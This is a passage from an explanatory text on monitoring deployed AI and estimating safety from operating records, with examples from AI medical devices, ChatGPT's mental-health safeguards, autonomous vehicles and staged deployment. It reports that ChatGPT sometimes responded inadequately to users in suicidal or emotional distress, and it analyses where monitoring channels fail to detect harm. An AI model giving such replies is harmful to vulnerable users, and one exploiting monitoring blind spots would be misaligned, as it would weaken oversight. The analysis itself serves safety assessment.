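In the United States, manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries, and precursors to these, meaning malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how well this reporting works for AI by matching 823 devices with 943 reports filed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 2010 and 2023.

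Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices produced over 98% of the reports, but in its own breakdown by product type, the four largest types account for only 82%. The reports are concentrated either way. The two products may be worse than others, more widely used, or made by companies that take reporting more seriously. The database does not record how often devices are used, so nobody can calculate a rate of reports per use.

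The reports also lack detail. In 73% of them, it is unclear whether a health professional made the report, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices in general, and none states where the event happened. Two reports concern deaths, and both say the death was unrelated to the device.

Babic and colleagues describe an error that could never be reported as an individual incident. A device tells each of 100 patients that they have an 80% chance of a disease, and 30 of them turn out to have it. No single patient's result is wrong, because someone with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. Finding the error requires comparing all 100 predictions with all 100 outcomes, and a system built around individual incidents doesn't assign anyone to do that.

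Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. They found nothing about 826 of them. Of the 43 devices that had been recalled, 22 had no entry in either source. Some of those problems must have been found another way, perhaps through the manufacturer's own tests or a customer's phone call, and a search by product name can miss entries. Still, anyone relying on the public sources would have had no warning for half of the recalled devices.

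AI devices have no equivalent of the hospital record review, so the share of harms that gets reported is unknown. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of the evidence on AI in healthcare, concludes that reports after release show that AI can be involved in harm but do not give reliable estimates of how often. This is true even though the field has mandatory reporting and a public database, which most chatbots and AI agents lack.

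### What each channel misses

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the wider field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It draws on three workshops held with practitioners in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Much of it reports what participants said was difficult, so it is better evidence of where the gaps are than of how large they are.

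**Usage logs** are the richest source a developer has. They contain both sides of every conversation, so they can reveal a harmful reply even if the user didn't notice or report it. But they don't record what happens after the conversation ends. Analysts also have to protect users' privacy. One way is to look only at aggregated patterns, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio. Rao and colleagues cite its developers as saying that the tool cannot establish what users intended or observe the full effects on society, and that stronger privacy means less detail. An analyst at the shop who saw only such summaries would learn that many customers ask about heaters, but could not follow up on any individual customer.

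**User reports** can describe what happened after the conversation. However, workshop participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys, so that the answers would come mainly from unhappy users. Some users don't know they can report a problem, or find it too much trouble. A user who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, and one who has become dependent on a chatbot may give it the highest rating.

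**Bug bounties** are payments to outsiders who find flaws, traditionally security flaws. They are good at showing what a determined attacker can make a system do, but the recipients are not usually people the system has harmed. Programmes also pay only for flaws that fit their rules. Participants in the NIST workshops said it was still unclear where to report troubling model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

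Outside researchers can ask questions the company has not thought of or would rather not ask. They can test a public product themselves, or recruit users and follow them over time. However, they seldom have the company's logs. Participants also complained that third-party evaluations are often done only once, and a study of last year's model may provide little evidence about the current one.

Incident databases gather cases from many companies, which no single developer can do. One workshop participant objected that the incidents these databases track are "so dependent on news coverage". Each database also has its own inclusion criteria. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that public sources leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's chain of thought (its written intermediate reasoning) or browser history, which investigators may need to find the cause of an incident. Engineers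 may therefore learn that an incident happened but not which claim in the safety case it refutes.

**Courts and the press** can force a company to pay attention, and lawyers can also demand internal records that journalists and researchers never see. But a lawsuit requires a victim or family who has already linked the harm to the AI system and is willing to go public, and newspapers report what is newsworthy, so both are more likely to bring out dramatic harm to identifiable people.

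These channels are less independent than they look in a list. For example, a lawsuit may lead to a news article, which becomes an entry in an incident database, which a researcher then counts. All four sources depend on one family having looked in the right place.

Companies also have reasons not to look for harms. Participants cited a lack of incentives to report incidents, and the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed mentions legal exposure and trade secrets. Measuring a harm creates a document that a plaintiff can later request.

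### Blind spots

A developer that publishes a model's weights receives no logs from the people who run it, so it cannot count harmful conversations. It also cannot correct every copy. The developer can still learn from researchers, news reports and any version it hosts itself, but users of the downloaded model may have changed it or removed its safeguards.

Under some business contracts, the provider does not keep the customer's conversations. The provider may be able to check the text automatically as it passes through, but only for problems it already knows about. If it discovers a new kind of harm in June, it cannot search May's conversations to find out how long the harm has been going on. Rao and colleagues also cite privacy commitments to business customers as an obstacle to sharing monitoring results.

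When a system belongs to a third party, each company holds only part of the evidence. The shop knows which customers own heaters, and its supplier knows how the same model answers safety questions for hundreds of other shops. If a customer reports a fire to the shop, that report may improve the shop's safety case without reaching the supplier's, so the two safety cases differ in their coverage of the same event. Rao and colleagues, quoting earlier work, write that a developer does not know how customers use its model unless those customers monitor that use and pass on what they find. Employers have a similar difficulty with staff who use AI tools at work through personal accounts.

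Slow harms are also hard to detect because they appear long after their cause. If relying on an AI tutor weakens a pupil's arithmetic, the effect may become clear only at an exam a year later. By then the pupil will have changed in many other ways, and the developer may have replaced the model several times. Finding the effect would require someone to follow pupils with and without the tutor for the whole year, starting before there was any sign of trouble.

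Harm can also be spread so thinly that few victims notice it. Suppose the shop's agent miscalculates postage and pays 80,000 customers $3 too little. Together they lose $240,000, but hardly anyone will check, and a customer who does will probably not bother to write in, so coverage through complaints is close to zero. Yet the shop could find the error in an afternoon by comparing what it owed with what it paid, because both figures are in its records. This is the same problem as Babic and colleagues' miscalibrated device, except that here one organisation holds all the data.

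Thinly spread harm is therefore hard to detect when nobody has the individual cases in one place, or when there is no correct figure to compare them with. If the agent made each customer a little more trusting of automated advice, the shop would have neither a record of those changes nor a correct level of trust to compare them with. Participants in the NIST workshops warned of the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

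### Emotional reliance and suicidal distress among ChatGPT users

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI after finding his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Everyone around him knew of the death immediately, but they learned of the connection with the chatbot only because his family searched the phone. The lawsuit and the news coverage made the problem widely known. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published around the same time, acknowledged that its systems had sometimes not behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It said the company was working to improve safeguards in long conversations, among other things.

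OpenAI already had baseline safety tests for suicide and self-harm. According to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company also said when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 that it was working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress. So it released the model knowing that its measurements were incomplete.

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October. On 27 October it published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which covers three areas and estimates how often users showed signs of serious distress. Each fall in the table is relative to the 15 August version of GPT-5, and the test scores are the share of responses that met OpenAI's definition of desired behaviour.

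| Possible sign in the conversation | Users per week | Estimated fall in inadequate responses in real use | Score on difficult test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 80% | 50% → 97% |

The small percentages of users represent large numbers of people. HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT’s mental health safeguards* reports 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

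These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users of any popular service will be suicidal, and many of the 1.2 million may have received a helpful reply. Estimating the harm requires at least the share of replies that were inadequate, but OpenAI published only the fall in that share, not its level. If the old model had failed in 10% of conversations about suicide, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, or 42,000 people a week, assuming one such conversation per person. If the old model had failed in 1%, the figure would be 4,200 people a week.

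The estimates are also sensitive to small errors in detection, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users are suicidal. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 2,350 people, of whom 57% are true cases. If the false alarm rate rises to 0.2%, the detector will flag about 3,350 people, an increase of more than 40% without any change in the users. OpenAI also expects its estimates to change as its definitions and methods develop, and warns that future figures may not be comparable with these. That would make the estimates hard to use in a safety performance indicator with a fixed threshold.

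It is also not always obvious whether a response is inadequate. Clinicians rating the same responses agreed in 71–77% of cases. They judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, an older model, across the three areas. That supports OpenAI's claim of improvement. The improvement looks smaller than in the company's own figures for real use, but those figures have a different baseline, and the clinicians rated only difficult conversations.

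The large rise in the test scores also calls for some caution. OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses. If it found them by looking at where earlier models had failed, a new model that failed in different places would also score better. OpenAI also grades the responses using the same definitions it uses to train the model. The August model's low scores don't measure how often it fails in ordinary use either, since most real conversations are easier.

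OpenAI then added two categories to its standard safety tests for future models: emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists them alongside established categories such as extremism and personal data. If these tests had existed in August, OpenAI would have had a reason to delay the release or fix the model first. It can now catch a similar weakness in a later model before release.

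Updating is most useful in a case like this, where a harm found after release became a check before the next release. But the people whose experiences prompted the check were already using the product when it was added. The check also covers only harms that OpenAI has identified. A future model could encourage gambling or isolate people from their families in ways that no current category describes.

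This domain was comparatively easy to start monitoring because the evidence was in text that OpenAI already held, so the company did not need new access to hospitals or homes. It still had to define what it was looking for, get clinicians to check the definitions and build a way to find rare conversations. More than 170 clinicians contributed, but the October update came within about two months of GPT-5's release.

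Searching the logs also meant that OpenAI did not have to rely on users to notice the harm, attribute it and report it. That matters most for emotional reliance, where the person affected may see nothing wrong. But a search can only detect harm that shows up in the conversation. OpenAI's estimates do not show whether a user later sought help, recovered or died. To learn that, the company would need information from families, doctors or coroners, and a way to link it to conversations without violating users' privacy.

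The shop could do something similar with its heater advice. An employee has already found 41 heater conversations in December's sample of 400. A heating engineer could read the replies and might find six dangerous ones, or 1.5% of the sample. If the agent has 4,000 conversations a month, it would be giving about 60 dangerous replies a month, which would be a good reason to stop it from answering heater questions that same day.

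## What a record without reported harm can prove

Suppose nobody at the online shop had read the conversations about heaters, and by the end of winter no customer had reported a fire. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on how likely they were to hear of a fire if there had been one. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, to calculate how much the lack of reports should lower their estimate of the probability that a fire occurred.

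### Updating on silence

Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that the agent's advice is causing fires. Let *s* be the probability that monitoring would have revealed those fires by now. If there are no false reports, an empty record can come about in two ways. Either the advice is causing fires and monitoring has missed them, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or it is causing none, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that it is causing fires, given the silence, is therefore

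*p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*).

If the engineers start at 20%, the result depends heavily on *s*:

| Chance that monitoring would have revealed the harm (*s*) | Calculation | Probability of harm after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.02 / 0.82 | 0.024 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 / 0.98 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.20 / 1.00 | 0.20 |

When *s* is zero, the record will be empty whether or not there are fires, so the engineers learn nothing from it.

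Coverage, *c*, is the chance that a single event is recorded, while *s* is the chance that at least one event is recorded over the whole period. If a harm has happened *k* times and each event is recorded independently, then *s* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^*k*. With the invented coverage of 3% for kitchen fires, three fires would give *s* = 0.09, and an empty inbox would lower the engineers' probability only from 20% to 18.6%. With 48% coverage for misdirected parcels, three lost parcels would give *s* = 0.86, and the same empty inbox would lower the probability from 20% to 3.4%.

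Waiting longer helps if each month brings a new chance of discovery. With an independent 10% chance every month, a year without reports would bring the probability down to 6.6%. But customers who blamed the heater in January will probably blame it in February too. Suppose the engineers think there is a 50% chance that reports of fires eventually get through and a 50% chance that they never do. Then the probability cannot fall below 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, however long they go without a report. To lower it further, they would have to check whether reports can reach them, for example by phoning a hundred customers who had asked about heaters.

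### The rule of three, with coverage

The same reasoning can put an upper bound on how often a harm occurs. If each use of a system has an independent probability *q* of causing harm, the chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applies this formula to self-driving cars. Setting the chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05. For small *q*, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *q* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, means that after *n* uses without harm, the 95% upper bound on the probability of harm per use is about 3/*n*.

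The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before seeing the record.

The formula also assumes that someone records every harm. With coverage *c*, a use leads to a *recorded* harm with probability *cq*, so the chance of a clean record is (1 − *cq*)^*n* and the bound becomes about 3/(*cn*). The shop's agent has 4,000 conversations a month, or 12,000 over a winter:

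| Harm with no recorded cases | Coverage | 95% upper bound per conversation | Number of cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any harm that is always recorded | 1 | 1 in 4,000 | 3 |
| Misdirected parcel | 0.48 | 1 in 1,920 | 6 |
| Kitchen fire | 0.03 | 1 in 120 | 100 |
| A harm nobody would report | 0 | None | Up to 12,000 |

A hundred fires would produce three reports on average, with a 5% chance of none. Only about 1,200 of the winter's conversations were about heaters, so among the customers at risk, the record cannot rule out a rate of one fire per 12 conversations. When *cn* is below about 3, the bound exceeds 1, so the record cannot rule out any rate of harm.

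The number of cases in the last column is 3/*c*, which does not depend on *n*. More use without a recorded harm lowers the bound on the rate, but the number of people who may have been harmed stays the same. This matters for popular AI products. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of weekly users soon accumulates a billion conversations, but if only one in a million cases of some harm reaches the developer, a clean record is compatible with three million cases. Car testing has the opposite difficulty, since test miles are slow and expensive to accumulate but a fatal crash rarely goes unnoticed.

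All of this rests on several assumptions, the first of which is that future uses will be like past ones. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, points out that such models assume an unchanging system in an unchanging world, although manufacturers keep updating their vehicles and conditions vary with season and place. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. The shop's summer pilot would not have met the assumption of unchanging conditions, and once the supplier replaced the model, the shop's records would not meet the same-version requirement.

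The uses must also be independent. The shop learns little about a second trick from five hundred attempts by one fraudster who always uses the same trick. Enough time must also have passed for harm to appear and for a report to arrive, so this week's conversations can't count as evidence about a slow harm.

Coverage is usually a guess. A range as wide as the one in the drug studies, 2% to 18%, changes the bound ninefold, so a cautious analyst would use the lowest value they could not rule out.

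Laboratory tests can avoid some of this uncertainty. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that handles 4,602 demands without a failure. This supports 99% confidence that the software fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests resemble real use and that the "oracle" that decides whether the software has failed is perfect. If the oracle missed half the failures, the same claim would need about 9,200 demands. After release, detecting failures depends on coverage, which is usually much worse than a test oracle.

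### Targets that operation alone cannot establish

Some targets are too strict to verify from a record without reported harm, even with perfect coverage. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

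Littlewood and Strigini ask what an assessor could conclude from failure-free operation alone. If the assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure the probability of surviving another *u* hours is *t*/(*t* + *u*). So the software has an even chance of lasting as long again, and only a one in ten chance of lasting another nine times as long. For an even chance of surviving another 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run without failure for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. They admit that this is a crude way to represent ignorance, but a better one would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

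Starting with an opinion does close the gap, but most of the resulting confidence comes from the opinion. In another example, the software has run for 1,000 hours and the assessor wants to believe that it has an even chance of lasting a million more. One set of prior beliefs that leads to this conclusion already gives the software a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours before the test begins, so the thousand hours of testing add only about four percentage points.

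In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated the average wait to see one failure in a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. The wait is more than 1.1 million years with a single copy, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

They found an exception. If a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the tests would take about 16 days. However, systems that receive few inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check whether each answer was correct. The second difficulty applies to the refund agent. The shop could generate a million questions about heaters overnight, but a heating engineer would need years to grade the replies.

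Engineers have long used reliability growth models to judge systems that people keep improving. These models extrapolate from the times between past failures, on the assumption that each failure leads to a repair. They work for modest reliability targets, but Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns from further testing and repair. In data from a command-and-control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times.

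Faults that cause frequent failures are usually found first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the system less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to a program from which testers had removed six bugs, and calculated that it would meet the flight target after 23 had been removed. Finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which a growth model cannot account for until it causes a failure. Correcting a system after each incident therefore works well for common harms but is very slow to remove rare ones.

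Kalra and Paddock applied this to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show at the 95% level that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. If its death rate were the same as human drivers', the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%, which would take about 400 years.

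A low injury rate is much easier to demonstrate because injuries are more common. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough. But Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that a quarter of injuries go unreported, which would put the true human rate at 103. A company that recorded every injury its cars caused and compared the total with official statistics would therefore be holding its cars to a stricter standard than human drivers.

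A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a fleet that size would already be a commercial service. If its cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people over that distance unless someone stopped them. After a few deaths, operating data could show that the cars were unsafe, but nobody would have that data when deciding whether it was acceptable to put them on the road.

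### How a strong prior shortens the wait

Engineers usually know something about a car before it reaches the road, from simulations, inspections and the design of its safety systems. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the driving record, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible accident rate. Few people could justify such a distribution. If they choose one for convenience, they add assumptions nobody has defended, and those assumptions can determine the result when the record contains few or no accidents.

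Conservative Bayesian inference requires engineers to state only one or two beliefs that they can defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to the RAND problem. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their cars have a death rate of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, which would make them 100 times safer than human drivers. They want to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

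In the worst case, there is a 90% probability that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 10% probability that they are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers. The second possibility is the hardest to detect of all those that would make the claim false. The calculation is easiest in odds:

1. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the cars are safe enough.
2. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the driving record has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
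3. After *n* miles without a death, the record has multiplied the odds by *e*^(*dn*), where *d* is the difference between the two death rates, 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.
4. Solving for *n* gives ln 2.11 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸), or about 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of the RAND figure. If the engineers had been only 10% confident at the start, their odds would have been 1 to 9, and the record would have had to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles. That is considerably more than the rule of three requires. The two 95% figures mean different things, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, but people use both to make the same decision.

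When some deaths go unreported, each mile is weaker evidence of safety. If the engineers learned of only half of all deaths, they would need 138 million miles instead of 69 million. If they learned of none, they would remain at their initial 90% confidence however far the cars drove. No amount of driving can justify a claim that the cars are more than 100 times safer, because the engineers never stated a reason to believe that.

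So the saving of 206 million miles depends on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can check by established methods without understanding the machine learning. But how well such a system works also depends on the situations the rest of the car puts it in. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, write that nobody can estimate its effectiveness separately from the particular vehicle. Zhao and colleagues themselves say that finding grounds for sufficiently strong prior beliefs is an unsolved problem.

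A company's track record is another possible source. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for an assessor who does not know beforehand how often a development method works. After *m* successes in *m* projects, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2). Eight successes would yield the required 90%. But the company would have to know that each of those eight products was 100 times safer than a human driver, which is hard to establish. The new product would also have to resemble the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software.

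A single accident can undo much of the benefit of a strong prior. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the company wants to claim a rate of at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles after one death. The conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles, 16 times as many as the classical calculation does.

A record that includes an accident also needs more detail than one that doesn't. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. Whether the log can distinguish between these two types of failure makes no difference to the assessment while there are no failures, but it can make a very large difference after just one.

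An assessor who knows only that the monitor failed can regain 95% confidence after enough further successes, but may never regain it with the same prior knowledge if they also know which kind of failure it was. That prior knowledge doesn't rule out that a good monitor would almost never fail in this particular way, so in the worst case the failure is overwhelming evidence that the monitor is bad. To be sure of being able to regain confidence, the assessor needs grounds for believing that even a good monitor would occasionally fail in each way.

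The assessor with the vaguer log therefore reaches the more favourable conclusion, despite using a method designed to be cautious. Salako and Muhammad assume that whatever the log contains is correct, so they do not model mislabelled outcomes, such as a failure recorded as a success.

### When the safety case may be wrong

The prior in these calculations often comes from a safety case, and safety cases can be mistaken. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how much this matters. Suppose a safety case concludes that the probability of an accident per use is at most *q*L, and the people who accept it are *pL* confident that it is right. If it is wrong, they are sure that the probability is at most some higher value, *q*H. Then the probability of an accident at the next use is at most

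*p*L·*q*L + (1 − *p*L)·*q*H.

In their example, *q*L is 10⁻⁹, *p*L is 99% and *q*H is 10⁻³. The first term is about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 10⁻⁵. That is about 10,000 times the figure in the safety case, and almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the case is wrong. Improving the claim from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would barely change the total, but raising confidence in the argument from 99% to 99.9% would cut it by a factor of ten.

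The weakest number is *q*H. If an assessor could not rule out that a mistaken case meant certain disaster, *q*H would be 1 and the total would be 1%. Bishop and colleagues think that mistaken safety claims have usually not been very dangerously wrong, though they mention the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how bad the errors can be. Their 2022 paper has more extreme examples. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong and by how much, so that the numbers in the formula rest on more than intuition.

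The formula suggests that it would be difficult to show that an AI system meets a very strict limit. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ per year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a developer's safety case puts the annual probability at 10⁻⁸, but the probability is 10⁻³ if the case is wrong. To stay below the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the case is right. That much confidence in an argument about a frontier model seems hard to justify.

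Operating experience can reduce the second term. In Bishop and colleagues' other example, assessors are 80% confident that the probability of an accident is at most 1 in 100,000 per use, and know nothing about the remaining 20%. At the start, they have to allow for the possibility that an accident is certain in that 20%, so the bound is 1 in 5. After 1,000 uses without an accident, the bound falls to about 1 in 10,000.

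Bishop and colleagues' 2011 paper explains how this happens. Successful operation makes it more likely that the safety case is right. It also makes the worst possibilities unbelievable, since a system that always fails would have failed on the first use. The most troublesome remaining possibility is a failure rate low enough to have had a fair chance of producing no failures so far, but high enough to matter in future. After 1,000 uses without failure, this rate is roughly 1 in 900. Under this worst-case assumption, the probability that the safety case is wrong has fallen from 20% to about 8%, and 8% of 1 in 900 accounts for most of the remaining bound.

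Adding coverage to the same calculation shows how much of the improvement depends on seeing the accidents:

| Uses without a recorded accident | Bound if every accident is recorded | Bound at 3% coverage | Bound at zero coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 36 | 1 in 5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 350 | 1 in 5 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 54,000 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 5 |

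With perfect coverage, early experience is the most valuable, and a modest amount of cautious use removes the most serious doubt. At 3% coverage the bound still falls, but it takes about 30 times as much use to reach the same value. At zero coverage the bound stays where it started. Even with perfect coverage, it can never fall below 1 in 100,000, the figure in the original claim.

The licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s shows how engineers can deal with such doubt. The reactor's software-based protection system was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. According to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree whether the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler, hardware-based backup could support a stronger claim than before. The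 regulators accepted the weaker figure. Extensive testing under statistically realistic conditions later supported it with high confidence.

The regulators relied on a second system whose safety was easier to argue for, rather than waiting for real emergencies to show whether the software in the first one worked. Testers then checked the claim about the first system. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing systems so that they don't depend on complex software being ultra-reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance under which a safety case could never assume that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

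An average risk per use also hides how much harm is possible when many people use a system. In the example with a bound of 10⁻⁵, a million uses would lead to about ten accidents on average. This average combines a 99% chance of a system that will almost certainly cause none with a 1% chance of one that will cause about 1,000. If the operator records every accident and can stop immediately, the bad system will cause one accident before it is withdrawn. If the operator records only 3% of accidents, the system will cause about 33 on average by the time the operator hears of one. If the operator records none, the system will stay in use and cause about 1,000.

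Operating evidence is therefore needed even when a prior bound is carefully argued, because only it can expose the 1% case in time to prevent most of the accidents. But it cannot justify the first use or reveal harms that nobody records, so for these the operator has to rely on reasons that existed beforehand. The shop's $20,000 monthly account limits refund losses in advance, and the engineers can check that money has no other way out by comparing the agent's payments with all the shop's bank statements every month. They have no such limit on the harm from the heater advice, and nothing like a bank statement to check it against.

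## Expanding use in steps, and when old evidence stops applying

Most operators introduce a new system through staged deployment, in which they expand use in steps and justify each step with evidence from the one before. The online shop might let its refund agent answer one customer in twenty for a month, then one in four, then everyone. The early steps limit how many people a bad system can harm while the shop gathers evidence for the later ones.

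*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to airliners. A successful type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights, but flight tests before certification might provide only 1,000, far too few to support a claim about the type's whole lifetime. The paper argues that certification requires confidence in only the first six months or so, when few aircraft of the type are flying. If those months pass without a failure, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

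### The confidence horizon

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) worked out the mathematics of this process, which they call confidence bootstrapping, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They use past accident-free operation to calculate how much longer the vehicles can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level, rather than trying to establish a very low accident rate. This amount of future operation is called the confidence horizon.

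Besides the operating record, the calculation needs one number, *P*p. This is the probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. Assessors have to judge it before operation begins, from the design, the verification and the tests. They claim to know nothing about how often the system would fail if it does have such a fault, so conservative Bayesian inference assumes the least favourable failure rate.

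Suppose *P*p is 92% and the system has completed 1,000 uses without a mishap. The chance of a mishap in the next 5,000 uses works out as follows:

1. The least favourable failure rate is again an intermediate one, here about one failure in 2,700 uses.
2. A system with that failure rate had a 69% chance of getting through the first 1,000 uses. The probability that the system is faulty therefore falls from 8% to (0.08 × 0.69)/(0.08 × 0.69 + 0.92), or 5.7%.
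3. If it is faulty, it has an 84% chance of failing at least once in the next 5,000 uses.
4. The chance of a mishap is therefore at most 5.7% × 84%, or 4.8%.

The assessors can be 95% confident about five times as much operation as they have seen. Which failure rate is the worst case depends on the question being asked. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that an assumption chosen to be pessimistic for one question can give an optimistic answer to another.

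The result depends only on the ratio of future to past operation, *k*. Bishop and colleagues calculated the *P*p required for various ratios:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation (*k*) | *P*p needed for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
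| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Assessors who initially gave a system only a 50% chance of being fault-free can still be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further fifth of its past operation. The longer the period they want to predict, the closer their initial confidence that the system is fault-free must be to the confidence they seek. To be 95% confident about a hundred times the past operation, they must have been about 95% confident at the start, so the operating record adds almost nothing.

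Another advantage of the method is that total risk stays bounded when an operator approves one stage after another, each with a 5% chance of a mishap. If *P*p really is 92%, the chance of any mishap over the system's whole life is at most 8%, however many stages there are.

### Growth uses up the horizon

If the fleet stays the same size, the horizon in calendar time is also five times the past. After a two-month pilot, the operator can be confident about the next ten months. A growing fleet gets through the same amount of operation sooner.

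Suppose a factory adds vehicles to a fleet at a constant rate. The fleet's total operation is then proportional to the square of the time since production began. A horizon of five times past operation means that the total can grow to six times its current value, so the elapsed time can grow by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. The horizon is therefore another 1.45 times the elapsed time. After one year, the company can be confident about roughly another year and a half, whatever the constant rate is.

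If the company opens a second, identical factory after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. Bishop and colleagues also simulate a small fleet for a restricted site such as a mine. After five vehicles have run for two years, the horizon is ten years at that fleet size. When production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the horizon drops to ten months. If the company makes only three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. The method can therefore help a company plan its expansion by showing how large a step the record can support.

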